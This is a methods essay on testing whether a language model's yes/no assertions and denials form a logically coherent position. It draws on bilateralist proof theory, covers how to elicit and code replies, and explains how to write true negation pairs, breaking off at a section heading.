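# Testing whether a language model's assertions and denials form a coherent position

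## What makes a set of assertions and denials coherent

A coherence test for a language model checks whether the model's answers can all be correct together. Suppose a user asks a model whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, then asks whether it is true that the bridge did not open before 1900, and the model answers yes both times. Someone who knew nothing about the bridge could still tell that one of the answers was wrong, since exactly one of the two claims must be true. Two such claims form a contradictory pair, and accepting both is a double acceptance.

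A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a yes one time and a no the next. Separate conversations normally share no memory. If the user asked the two questions about the bridge in separate conversations, the model computed the second answer without access to the first. If the user asked both in one conversation, the first "yes" was part of the text from which the model computed the second answer. Saying that a model asserts or denies a claim means here that it produced the sort of words a person would use to accept the claim or rule it out. This leaves open whether the model believes anything or becomes answerable for anything.

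### Positions

A speaker's position is a pair [X : Y], where X is the set of claims the speaker has asserted and Y is the set of claims the speaker has denied. If the speaker withholds on a claim, neither asserting nor denying it, the claim is in neither set.

The idea of judging a set of assertions and a set of denials together comes from a puzzle in proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as objects in their own right. Gerhard Gentzen wrote rules for classical logic using sequents, lines of the form X ⊢ Y, read as "X entails Y", in which Y may contain several conclusions. The usual reading is that if everything in X is true, then at least one thing in Y is true. This is clear as a statement about truth, but people do not ordinarily argue from premises to several conclusions at once. In *Multiple Conclusions*, the logician Greg Restall (2005) gave a more recognisable reading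 in terms of speech acts, on which it is incoherent to assert everything in X while denying everything in Y. Restall (2019) expressed the same idea by calling the position [X : Y] "out of bounds". When X and Y each contain one claim, this gives the familiar idea that an argument from A to B is valid if nobody can coherently assert A and deny B.

Golan (2024), in *Bilateralism, coherence, and incoherence*, illustrates the reading with days of the week. Asserting "Today is Friday" while denying "Tomorrow is Saturday" is incoherent, but asserting "Today is Friday" while denying "Tomorrow is Monday" is fine. None of these sentences contains "not", "and" or "or", so the clash comes from the meaning of the words, not from their logical form. To catch it with formal rules, one must add the step from Friday to Saturday as an extra axiom. Test writers often run into the same problem. "The bridge opened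 in 1898" conflicts with "The bridge is newer than the station, which opened in 1905", but a checker can detect this only if it can tell that 1898 is earlier than 1905.

For example, a model might assert "The bridge opened in 1898 or in 1899" and "The bridge did not open in 1898", but answer no when asked whether the bridge opened in 1899. If p is the claim that it opened in 1898 and q is the claim that it opened in 1899, the model's position is [p or q, not-p : q]. Three rules of classical logic, in Restall's reading, are enough to show that this position is out of bounds. First, asserting and denying the same claim is out of bounds, whatever else one says. Second, if asserting p would put a position out of bounds, and asserting q would too, then so would asserting "p or q". Third, if denying p would put a position out of bounds, then so would asserting not-p.

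1. p ⊢ p, q. This position asserts p and denies p (and denies q as well), so it is out of bounds.
2. q ⊢ p, q. This one asserts q and denies q, so it is out of bounds too.
3. p or q ⊢ p, q. This follows from lines 1 and 2 by the rule for "or".
4. p or q, not-p ⊢ q. This follows from line 3 by the rule for "not", which exchanges the denial of p for the assertion of not-p.

Any two of the three answers can be correct together. If the bridge opened in 1899, both assertions are true. If it opened in 1898, the model is right to assert "1898 or 1899" and to deny 1899. If it opened in 1920, the model is right to reject both years. A test that compared answers only two at a time would therefore pass this model.

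By a standard rule called weakening, a position that is out of bounds stays out of bounds no matter how many assertions and denials the speaker adds. The speaker can restore coherence only by taking back one of the three answers.

### Is denying a claim the same as asserting its negation?

In that example the model asserted not-p but denied q, and the notation kept the two on different sides. Gottlob Frege saw no real difference between them. He thought that denying that the bridge opened in 1898 is the same as asserting that it did not, and Peter Geach and Michael Dummett agreed. The argument relies on sentences such as "If the bridge did not open in 1898, the plaque is wrong". A person who says this neither asserts nor denies that the bridge opened in 1898, so the "not" must be part of the sentence's content rather than a sign of an act of denial. Once a language has a "not" of that kind,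 speakers can assert a negation whenever they would deny something, and a separate act of denial seems unnecessary.

Many philosophers thought this settled the matter. Humberstone's *The revival of rejective negation* (2000) describes how Huw Price and Timothy Smiley reopened it. Humberstone agrees with them that Frege's argument does not refute the view, though he has his own doubts about it. The view, now called bilateralism, is that denial is as basic as assertion and that "not" should be explained in terms of denial, rather than the reverse. Ian Rumfitt developed it into a proof system in "'Yes' and 'No'" (2000). He puts a plus sign before a sentence to mark its assertion and a minus sign to mark its denial, much as one might answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is so. In the rules as Simonelli states them in *There is a Logical Negation*, a speaker is committed to asserting not-A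 exactly when committed to denying A, and to denying not-A exactly when committed to asserting A. The two acts in each pair remain distinct, although they have the same consequences. Frege's conditional sentence is then only a weak objection, because a bilateralist can agree that "not" is part of the content and claim only that denial explains what it contributes there.

Dummett complained that treating denial as a second basic act, alongside assertion, multiplies the rules of inference, and he later doubted that anyone could explain classical negation this way without begging the question. Ferreira (2008), in *The Co-ordination Principles*, grants that the approach is intelligible but finds a technical fault in Rumfitt's rules for how assertion and denial interact (for instance, if asserting p leads to incoherence, deny p). *Coordination and Harmony in Bilateral Logic* (del Valle-Inclan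 and Schlöder, 2023) still addresses that fault. Part of the difficulty is whether one can restrict these rules to sentences without logical words. Simonelli reports that this is possible in systems that allow several conclusions but not in systems that allow only one, and cites an argument that the failure is harmless.

Mark Textor's objection bears more directly on testing. Smiley and Rumfitt gave some "no" answers to yes-or-no questions as everyday examples of denial. According to Incurvati and Smith, Textor replied that this suggestion leaves bilateralists facing a version of Frege's problem about embedded sentences. If Textor is right, the word "no" is a less reliable sign of denial than it seems.

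Testers of language models can leave much of this dispute open. Under classical rules, asserting not-p and denying p have the same consequences, so the scoring is the same whether they are one act or two. The distinction is still needed because answering "no" to a claim and answering "yes" to its negation are separate outputs. The test is meant to find out whether a model that gives one also gives the other, and defining them as the same act would assume that it does.

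Speakers also use "no" in a way that no account treats as a denial. If someone says that a bridge opened in 1898, a local historian might answer, "No, it opened in 1898 or 1899, and the records don't settle which." The historian refuses the claim without ruling it out, which Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder call weak rejection. In their account, which Simonelli summarises, a conversation has a positive common ground of claims the parties treat as accepted and a negative one of claims they treat as ruled out. Speakers assert a claim to add it to the positive common ground, deny it to add it to the negative one, and weakly reject it only to keep it out of the positive one. A speaker who weakly rejects a claim is therefore opposing something that someone has said, which a speaker who merely withholds need not be doing.

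The historian can weakly reject both "It opened in 1898" and "It did not open in 1898" without being incoherent, because the historian may not know which is true. A tester who records every "no" as a denial will therefore report conflicts between answers that were only cautious.

### Three conflicts and four logics

When the notation separates denials from assertions, "contradiction" can mean three things. A speaker may assert both p and not-p, as in the double acceptance about the bridge. A speaker may assert p and also deny p, as when a model gives an answer and then rejects it. Or a speaker may deny both p and not-p, which is a double rejection. Classical logic rules out all three, and its rules for "not" convert any one of them into any other. Other logics can rule out one without ruling out another.

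The usual reason for leaving classical logic is a sentence such as the liar, "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Paraconsistent logics tolerate some contradictions, and in LP, Graham Priest's "logic of paradox", a sentence may be both true and false. Paracomplete logics tolerate gaps, and in K3 a sentence may be neither true nor false. FDE ("first-degree entailment"), which is weaker than both LP and K3, allows sentences of either kind. If denying a claim means opposing its assertion, the logics treat the three conflicts as follows.

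| Conflict | Classical | LP (contradictions tolerated) | K3 (gaps tolerated) | FDE (both tolerated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserting p and asserting not-p | out of bounds | allowed | out of bounds | allowed |
| Asserting p and denying p | out of bounds | out of bounds | out of bounds | out of bounds |
| Denying p and denying not-p | out of bounds | out of bounds | allowed | allowed |

The entries follow from three sequents. The top row depends on explosion, the principle that p and not-p together entail every sentence, which classical logic and K3 keep. The middle row depends only on p entailing p, which holds in all four logics. The bottom row depends on the law of excluded middle, "p or not-p", which classical logic and LP keep.

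"Allowed" here means allowed in principle, for some claims. Someone who believes in gluts (sentences that are both true and false) does not accept every contradiction.

The table also depends on what denial means, and Simonelli separates two senses. In the sense the table uses, to deny p is to challenge the assertion of p. Priest uses the word this way when he writes that someone who thinks A and not-A are both true may assert not-A without thereby denying A. *A Paradox of Rejection* explains that he needs such an act because two people who both accept A and not-A do not disagree. On that paper's account, disagreement therefore requires one person to accept a claim and another to reject it. In Simonelli's preferred sense, to deny p is to take p to be false, which has the same consequences as asserting not-p. In this sense, the table's three rows are equivalent, because asserting p while denying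 p amounts to asserting both p and not-p, and so does denying both p and not-p. Classical logic and K3 rule out all three combinations, while LP and FDE allow them.

Of the three conflicts, a model's rejecting an answer that it still maintains is the strongest evidence of incoherence. Even a weak "no" conflicts with maintaining the answer, because one cannot put a claim into the common ground and keep it out at the same time. Similarly, in Simonelli's system, making a move and challenging the same move is incoherent in all four logics. Double rejection is the weakest evidence, because both rejections may be weak.

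Accepting both p and not-p could reflect a considered belief in gluts, claims that are both true and false, or it could be plain confusion. Restall distinguishes the two. A confused person may believe both p and not-p but, when asked, takes the assertion of either to rule out the other, and so holds two conflicting positions. Someone who takes p to be both true and false is prepared to assert not-p without ruling out p. There is little reason to attribute a belief in gluts when the question is when a bridge opened. Even Lucas Rosenblatt, who defends a non-classical treatment of some paradoxical positions, grants that they are "very rare and infrequent" (quoted by Golan). Classical rules are a sensible default for plain factual questions, provided that the tester states that they apply and either leaves out liar sentences and borderline cases of vague words ("is a tall building") or gives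 them their own rules.

### Objections to the coherence reading

Rumfitt accepts that denial is basic but not what Restall builds on it. Restall (2009), in *Rumfitt on Multiple Conclusions, Part 1*, quotes his complaint that Restall "overplays his hand" in explaining entailment through the mental state of accepting all of X and rejecting all of Y. Self-defeat in general is too wide a notion to explain entailment. In an example of the kind G. E. Moore made famous, it is absurd to assert "The bridge opened in 1898" and deny "I believe that the bridge opened in 1898", yet the first claim does not entail the second. Restall has in mind a narrower kind of self-defeat, in which the claims themselves undercut one another, as when somebody asserts "p or q" and denies both p and q. I think the hard question is whether one can describe that narrower kind without already relying on the notion of entailment.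 Golan sets the mental version aside and speaks only of conversational norms, which suits the testing of models because a transcript is available and a mental state may not be.

Dicher (2021), in *Ask not what bilateralist intuitionists can do for Cut*, doubts that the reading is neutral between logics, as its proponents had hoped, because of a rule called Cut. In terms of positions, Cut means that for any claim A, a speaker with a coherent position could coherently add either the assertion of A or the denial of A. Dicher argues that this comes very close to the law of excluded middle, which intuitionists do not accept, so they have reason to object to Cut. David Ripley also rejects Cut, but because some paradoxical sentences can be neither coherently asserted nor coherently denied. Even where Cut holds, it concerns only what a speaker could add, so a model that withholds a verdict does not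 violate it.

Golan's own challenge targets an assumption often made alongside this reading, that coherence and incoherence are equally basic notions, rather than the reading itself. Rosenblatt defended that assumption in 2019 with a calculus that has one set of rules for deriving that a position is incoherent and another for deriving that it is coherent. Golan starts with only the rules for incoherence and adds two more. By the first, if a position is both coherent and incoherent, an absurdity follows: the empty position, which contains no assertions or denials, is out of bounds. By the second, if supposing that a position is incoherent leads to that absurdity, one may conclude that the position is coherent. From these rules, Golan derives every rule for coherence in Rosenblatt's calculus.

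The reverse derivation fails, most clearly for "or". If asserting A is coherent, then so is asserting "A or B". The converse does not hold, because B may be the only one of the two that the speaker can coherently assert. Since the derivation would need the rules for coherence to hold in reverse as well, Golan concludes that incoherence comes first.

Golan reports a referee's objection that a result about one formal system may not establish a general claim about the two notions. Golan concedes that more work is needed but maintains that the burden now lies with the other side. Another weakness is the requirement that a good calculus derive the links between the two notions by its own rules. One could instead declare a position coherent whenever no proof of its incoherence exists, which can be checked mechanically for simple propositional logic. Golan rejects this alternative as unexplanatory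 but does not argue for the requirement, so a defender of parity can contest it.

Whichever side is right, a tester can show that a position is incoherent by pointing to a clash, as in the four lines about the bridge. Showing that a position is coherent requires showing that it contains no clash at all. If the claims use only "not", "and" and "or" as logical words, a computer can always settle the question in finite time. Once they also use "all" and "some", there is no complete system of rules for deriving coherence, a limit that Golan mentions in passing. So when a tester finds no conflict, the strength of that result depends on how thorough the search was.

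### Coherence and truth

A model that asserts "The bridge opened in 1850" and denies "The bridge opened in 1851" has a coherent position, even if the assertion is false because the bridge opened in 1899. Coherence does not require truth, so a consistent piece of fiction is coherent too.

At least under classical rules, a position that is out of bounds must contain at least one mistake, either a false assertion or the denial of a truth. If everything a speaker has asserted (X) is true and everything the speaker has denied (Y) is false, then the actual facts are a case in which X does not entail Y, so the position is within bounds. This argument doesn't depend on what the facts about the bridge are, so a tester without an answer key can still rely on it.

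Testers can use contradictory pairs to calculate a minimum number of wrong answers. Suppose a tester puts 100 such pairs to a model, 200 questions in all, and the model answers each question with a full yes or a full no. In 20 pairs, it gives the same answer to both questions. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong and the model's accuracy is at most 90 per cent. The test doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. In each of the other 80 pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong, and the test doesn't show which.

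If a test pairs each claim with its negation, a model that gets every question backwards will show no conflict within any pair, because it is coherent to assert a false claim and deny its true negation. Larger sets of questions can reveal answers that don't fit together in any coherent position. If the bridge opened in 1899, for example, the model would assert the false claim "It opened in 1898" and deny the true claim "It opened in 1898 or in 1899".

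## Deciding what counts as an assertion or a denial by a model

The calculation with 100 contradictory pairs assumed that one speaker gave all 200 answers and that every answer was a full yes or a full no. Either assumption may be false for a language model. Before collecting any answers, the tester has to decide whose position is being tested, then how to ask for verdicts, and then which replies to count as assertions and denials. A tester who makes these decisions after seeing the answers can choose rules that create or remove a contradiction.

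### Whose position is under test

If a model tells one user that a bridge opened in 1898 and tells another that it did not, the two answers contradict each other only if they belong to the same speaker. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates that philosophers have proposed for the speaker. It might be the model, meaning the fixed set of trained numbers behind every conversation, or the hardware. It might also be a "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, or a thread, which covers the whole conversation even if the service switches models during it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, the characters that a model can adopt.

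These philosophers want to know which candidate, if any, is a mind. A tester can leave that question open and choose the unit that suits the test. Hardware suits no test, because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip may serve many conversations. A single conversation is the right unit for testing whether a user can rely on what the model said earlier. A company that runs a chatbot will want to pool many conversations under one system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Testing a claim about the model in general requires many conversations under many system prompts. Whatever the unit, the tester should record which model produced each answer, since some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model without notice.

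A conflict within one conversation means something different from a conflict between two conversations. Within a conversation, the same user received both answers. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the model's unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the model's internal processing carries forward much more. On either view, the first answer was available when the model computed the second. Between separate conversations, chance alone can produce a conflict. If a model answers yes to a question with probability 0.7, two conversations will disagree on it 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

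Agreement between answers in the same conversation is harder to interpret, because the first answer may influence the second. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to act, then measured how they acted on a set of tasks. On a task that tested whether a model went along with other people's opinions, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at +0.47 when both were in one conversation and at −0.07 when they were in separate ones. The questionnaire answers were fairly stable between the two arrangements (+0.59), but the behaviour was not (−0.02). On an honesty task, the correlation between intentions and behaviour fell only from +0.67 in one conversation to +0.53 in separate ones. Over all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a reliably positive correlation across separate conversations. The study did not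 compare claims with their negations, but an earlier answer left in view could make yes-or-no verdicts look more settled in the same way. A tester who wants to describe the model rather than one conversation should therefore ask about a claim and its negation in separate conversations.

What a model asserts or denies while playing a persona should be recorded separately from what it asserts or denies out of character. A model may assert that the Sun goes round the Earth when playing Aristotle, but will deny it out of character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 historical personas using probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Prompting a model to play a figure changed what it said but had little effect on the probes' signal for truth. Even after the researchers trained Llama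 3.3 70B on in-character answers, false claims that the figure would have believed moved only 0.05 along a scale on which 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged, the model stood by such claims 14 per cent of the time. A more intensive method of character training raised these figures to 0.124 and 62 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may track something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Separate records are still needed if so, because the model was giving Aristotle's answer at the user's request.

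A tester also can't discard everything a model says in character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the ordinary assistant is itself a character that the model learned to simulate. Whether a statement made in character counts as an assertion depends on what the user asked for. If a museum names its chatbot Ada and invites visitors to ask Ada about the bridge, Ada's answers are assertions in the sense used here, and the museum's system prompt determines the unit being tested.

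### Ways of asking for a verdict

A forced yes or no is cheap to collect and easy to score. It shows which answer a model gives when it has to choose, and it suits large screening runs on claims that a competent speaker would know. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used fixed choices because it collected millions of responses, and longer replies would have made the work unaffordable. But the format doesn't let the model withhold judgment. Some prompts rule this out explicitly, such as an example in *The Unsampled Truth* (2026): "If unsure, make your best guess." Two conflicting answers to such a prompt may both be guesses.

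The wording of the question also determines what a "no" means. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave small models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them, then whether its negation did. One model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave "yes" an average probability of about 6 per cent and "no" about 94 per cent. Mohammad and Hasan call this abstention, but the noes were answers. When the premises leave a matter open, neither the conclusion nor its negation follows, so two noes are correct. Many of the model's noes were mistaken, because it responded in much the same way when the premises did settle the matter. A tester who wants denials should ask "Is it true?", because "Does it follow?" invites only a weak rejection.

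Offering "uncertain" as a third answer solves the main problem with forced choice and is the best default for testing plain factual claims. A smaller problem is that "uncertain" can mean that the model lacks the information, that nobody can answer the question, or that the question contains a false assumption. A model can also avoid every conflict by always answering "uncertain", so the tester has to report coverage, the share of items on which the model gave a usable verdict.

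Rating scales record how strongly a model agrees or disagrees with a claim, but the tester must still decide which ratings count as assertions. This is difficult because models avoid the ends of the scale. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that extreme ratings made up 27 per cent of human answers to a survey and 2.4 per cent of those from gpt-5.4-mini. If only the top rating counts as assertion, a model like this asserts almost nothing. If any rating above the midpoint counts, a model that gives 4 out of 5 to both a claim and its negation has contradicted itself, though it may only have a habit of agreeing mildly. Scales are therefore better for comparing the strength of answers than for finding contradictions.

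Free text is closest to what users receive, and it preserves the difference between "No, it opened in 1899" and "No, the records don't settle it". It can also reach topics on which models refuse direct questions. *POW* (2025), an audit of 27 models' political views, inferred stances from longer writing partly because this indirect method draws fewer refusals. However, a stance inferred from an essay is weaker evidence of assertion than a direct answer, and every free-text reply needs coding. Free text is worth the extra work for confirming conflicts found with a less laborious format.

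With some models, the tester can skip the reply and read off the probability that the next word would be "yes" or "no". The usual calculation, which Mohammad and Hasan use, rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

score for yes = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Rescaling the first-word probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to 1 gives the same result every time and shows near ties that a single reply would hide. But it ignores every other way the reply might begin. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01, and the remaining 0.97 goes to words that would open a refusal or an explanation. The rescaled score for "yes" is 0.67, which looks like a moderate assertion even though the model would almost certainly have begun with something other than "yes" or "no". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-word probabilities badly misrepresented models' written answers, and warned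 especially about topics on which refusals are likely. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises earlier work that found a worse mismatch in models that follow instructions poorly.

The choice of answer words matters too. When Mohammad and Hasan replaced "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false" or "entailed" and "refuted", their measure of how readily a model answers yes fell by up to 0.15. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but there were only four and they were already far apart. Probabilities are most useful for studying open models in detail, if the tester also reports the unscaled values.

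Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tester has to choose whether to allow it. A model that reasons first may also consider the negated question and settle both at once, while a test without reasoning measures the immediate answer. It is sensible to use the setting that users will have and do a smaller run in the other for comparison. Both questions in a pair should use the same setting. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several of these methods, including first-word probabilities, restricted choices with and without reasoning, and classified free text, and the choice of method changed the results.

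Reasoning also contains sentences that the tester should not code as assertions, such as suppositions ("Suppose it opened in 1898") and dates that the model considers and then drops. Only the final reply should count towards the position. If the tester reads answer-word probabilities after the reasoning, they apply only to that sample of reasoning, and another sample may give different probabilities.

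### Do forced answers match free text?

Doubts about forced choice first arose over political questionnaires. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that models' answers to one such test flipped when researchers forced the models to pick from multiple-choice options, and changed again in open-ended settings. Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed, partly because the studies compare different things.

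The most direct comparison of short and free answers comes from *The One-Word Census* (2026), which asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a colour, then asked again without the length limit. When the models had a clear favourite, it was usually the same in both formats. "Oak", for example, made up 94 per cent of the one-word answers and 95 per cent of the free ones. Painters were an exception, where Picasso led the one-word answers and Van Gogh led the free ones. Individual models were less consistent, as how unusual a model's answers were in one format correlated only moderately (0.58) with how unusual they were in the other.

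Questionnaires about values and personality fare much worse. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight models' ratings of themselves with the probabilities they gave to realistic replies to users. Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlations between questionnaires and replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire scores did predict which of the replies they found close to their own thinking, which suggests that the replies reflected the same values and traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, replaced the human questionnaires with items about typical chatbot habits, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' descriptions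 of themselves still barely matched what 151 people saw in 2,500 samples of the models' writing (an average correlation of 0.09).

These low correlations do not show that models give one verdict when forced to choose and another in free text. A model that describes itself as brief and then writes at length shows a mismatch between self-report and habit. The *Census* did put the same question in two formats, but none of the three studies compared yes-or-no verdicts on plain factual claims with free replies about those claims. There is no general correction to apply either, because the studies that *GYROval* (2026) reviews disagree about which way forced choice biases answers, and some found the formats fairly consistent. The tester should put a sample of the test's own claims in both formats and report how often the verdicts match.

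### Coding the replies

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that chatbots appear to do many things with sentences besides asserting them, such as quoting, playing and pretending. People worry when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but much less when the same falsehood appears in a story they asked for. Williams and Bayne also say that listeners expect someone who asserts a claim to defend it if challenged, give reasons for it, not immediately contradict it, and take it back if it proves unsupported. A coder can apply this by asking whether it would be fair to respond to a reply with "But is that true?"

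The codes below are for the claim "The bridge opened in 1898". Each reply answers a direct question about that claim unless the last column describes another request.

| Reply | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, in 1898." | Assertion | It accepts the claim without reservation. |
| "No, it opened in 1899." | Denial | The other date rules 1898 out. The reply also asserts 1899. |
| "No, the records only narrow it down to 1898 or 1899." | Weak rejection | It refuses the claim but leaves it open. |
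| "There's a fair chance it was 1898." | Withholding | It asserts only that 1898 is possible or likely, which fits with a later "but it may not have been". |
| "I can't help with that." | Withholding | A refusal gives no verdict. The coder should log it separately from "I don't know". |
| "If the plaque is right, it opened in 1898." | Withholding | It asserts the conditional but neither of its parts. |
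| "The plaque reads 'Opened 1898'." | Non-assertion | The user asked for the wording of the plaque, and the reply asserts only that. |
| "I cut the ribbon myself in 1898!" | Non-assertion | The user asked the model to play the engineer. If the engineer persona is the unit under test, this is an assertion. |
| "My side holds that it opened in 1898." | Non-assertion | The user assigned the model this side of a debate. |

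Withholding and non-assertion both keep the claim out of the model's position, but only withholding lowers coverage. A non-assertion doesn't answer the test question, so the tester should ask the question directly, outside the story or debate.

Context can affect how a statement should be coded. If the user asks when the bridge opened and the model replies "1898, according to the plaque", it is offering the date as its answer, so the coder should record an assertion unless the model adds that the plaque is unreliable. If the model instead replies "If the plaque is right, the bridge opened in 1898", the coder should record only the conditional. The 1898 date follows if the model has elsewhere asserted that the plaque is right, but the coder should leave that inference to the logical check.

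Hedged answers are the hardest to classify. "I think it opened in 1898" may express doubt or just politeness. A rule that counts every hedged answer as neither an assertion nor a denial will leave a model that hedges out of politeness with almost no position, while a rule that ignores hedges will make a model that hedges when uncertain look contradictory. The safest approach is to list the hedges in the written rules, score the test under both a strict rule and a lenient one, and report both results.

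### Checking the coders

At least two people should independently code a sample of the replies, without seeing the model's answer to the paired question. A coder who has just read "yes" to the negation may read a vague reply as a "yes" too, or try too hard not to.

The percentage of replies on which two coders agree can mislead when most replies are easy to classify. Suppose two coders sort 200 replies into plain verdicts and everything else. Each puts 20 replies under "everything else", but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90 per cent. Coders who assigned the same proportions at random would agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 30 replies that at least one coder put under "everything else", they agreed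 on 10. The coders should discuss their disagreements, amend the rules and code a fresh sample, and the tester should report any disagreements that remain.

Testers usually use software when they have thousands of replies to classify. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) used an automatic stance detector on open answers to survey questions. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) describes a simple program that picks the answer option that overlaps most with the reply, and a trained model that can return "not present" when no option fits well enough. Word overlap works poorly for coherence tests because a denial can share almost all its words with the claim it negates, as in "The bridge did not open in 1898". A "not present" option is useful in these tests because without it the software must classify every refusal as an assertion or a denial.

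When a language model codes replies, its codes need to be checked against human codes, not just those of other models. In Contreras's study, human raters and model judges agreed moderately overall (0.51). For the trait of responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human raters'. Song and colleagues avoided coding open replies because earlier work had found this error-prone.

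Even a small error rate matters when real conflicts are rare. Suppose a model gives clear verdicts on 500 contradictory pairs and contradicts itself in 10 of them, and a coder reverses 2 per cent of the verdicts at random. The coder will create about 19 false conflicts among the 490 coherent pairs, so roughly two-thirds of the recorded conflicts will be coding errors. A person should therefore read both replies in every pair the software flags, as well as in a random sample of the pairs it passes. The human-coded sample should include many hedges, refusals and weak rejections, with a separate error rate for each code, because a coder that makes no errors on plain answers may still misclassify these.

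## Writing a claim and its negation

If a claim and its supposed negation can both be true, or both be false, the test will record a conflict in a model that made no mistake, even if the model's answers are coded perfectly. Many pairs that look like opposites have one of these faults.

### Contradictories and contraries

"All the town's bridges are stone" and "None of the town's bridges are stone" are what logicians call contraries. They cannot both be true of a town that has bridges, but both are false if the town has one stone bridge and one steel one. The contradictory of "All the town's bridges are stone" is "At least one of the town's bridges is not stone". "Some of the town's bridges are stone" and "Some of the town's bridges are not stone" are not contradictories either, because both are true of the town with one stone bridge and one steel one.

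The tester needs to know whether the pairs are contradictories or contraries, because a model that rejects both of two contraries may be right. In the earlier calculation, the model gave the same answer to both claims in 20 contradictory pairs, which proved at least 20 mistakes. If those pairs were contraries, and the model accepted both claims in 8 of them and rejected both in the other 12, its answers would prove only that it made at least 8 mistakes.

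If a town has no bridges, "All the town's bridges are stone" and "None of the town's bridges are stone" are both true in modern logic, though many readers would call neither true. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to write about groups that certainly have members.

| First claim | Faulty partner | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All the town's bridges are stone." | "None of the town's bridges are stone." | Both are false if only some are stone. | Change the partner to "At least one of the town's bridges is not stone." |
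| "The bridge opened before 1900." | "The bridge opened after 1900." | Both are false if it opened in 1900 or never opened. | Change the partner to "The bridge did not open before 1900." |
| "The council closed the bridge because of the flood." | "The council did not close the bridge because of the flood." | The partner can mean that the flood led the council to keep the bridge open. Both are then false if the council closed it for repairs. | Change the partner to "It is not the case that the council closed the bridge because of the flood." |
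| "The council should demolish the bridge." | "The council should not demolish the bridge." | Both are false if either choice is acceptable. | Change both, to "It would be wrong for the council to demolish the bridge" and "It would not be wrong for the council to demolish the bridge." |

### Where pairs go wrong

The flood example is a problem of scope, meaning how much of the sentence the "not" applies to. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) presents a test built around negations that apply to only part of a clause. For instance, "The council opened the bridge with no ceremony" contains a negation but still means that the council opened the bridge. Words such as "all" cause similar problems. "All the bridges did not close" can mean that none closed or that some stayed open, so a test should use "none" or "not all". A claim with two parts, such as "The bridge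 opened in 1898 and has four arches", is false if either part is false, so negating both parts produces a contrary.

A presupposition is something a claim takes for granted. "The council has stopped charging tolls" and "The council has not stopped charging tolls" both take for granted that it once charged them. If it never did, a careful speaker might accept neither claim. A model may not object to the false presupposition. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) cites earlier research that found models tend to accept false presuppositions. The tester can avoid the problem by asking about dated facts, such as whether the council charged tolls in 1950 and whether it did in 2000.

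When a claim uses a vague word, a sensible person might reject both the claim and its negation in borderline cases. "The bridge is long" should therefore become "The bridge is more than 200 metres long", with the negation "The bridge is not more than 200 metres long". Claims in the present tense need a date, because "The bridge is open to lorries" may have been true when someone wrote the model's training text and false when the tester asks. A claim about when the bridge opened may also need to define "opened", if traffic crossed the bridge before the official ceremony.

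The usual error in negating a conditional is to negate only the second half. "If the river floods, the council closes the bridge" and "If the river floods, the council does not close the bridge" are not negations of each other, because on an everyday reading both are false if the council closes the bridge in some floods and not in others. A claim about past floods is easier to negate. The negation of "The council closed the bridge in every flood between 1950 and 2000" is "In at least one flood between 1950 and 2000, the council did not close the bridge".

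Audits of language models often use moral claims with "should". Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas, such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". Four small open models disagreed with the "should" version 76 per cent of the time and with the "should not" version 77 per cent of the time. These answers could be coherent if the models considered most of the actions permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun accept that the two versions are contraries, which can both be false, but they reject this explanation because human coders found that only one of 198 sampled replies expressed such a view. However, their prompt did not offer that view as an option, and the models had to choose before giving reasons, so the format may have hidden it. A pair such as "Robbing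 the store would be wrong" and "Robbing the store would not be wrong" avoids this ambiguity because a coherent position cannot reject both.

### "Not", "it is false that" and antonyms

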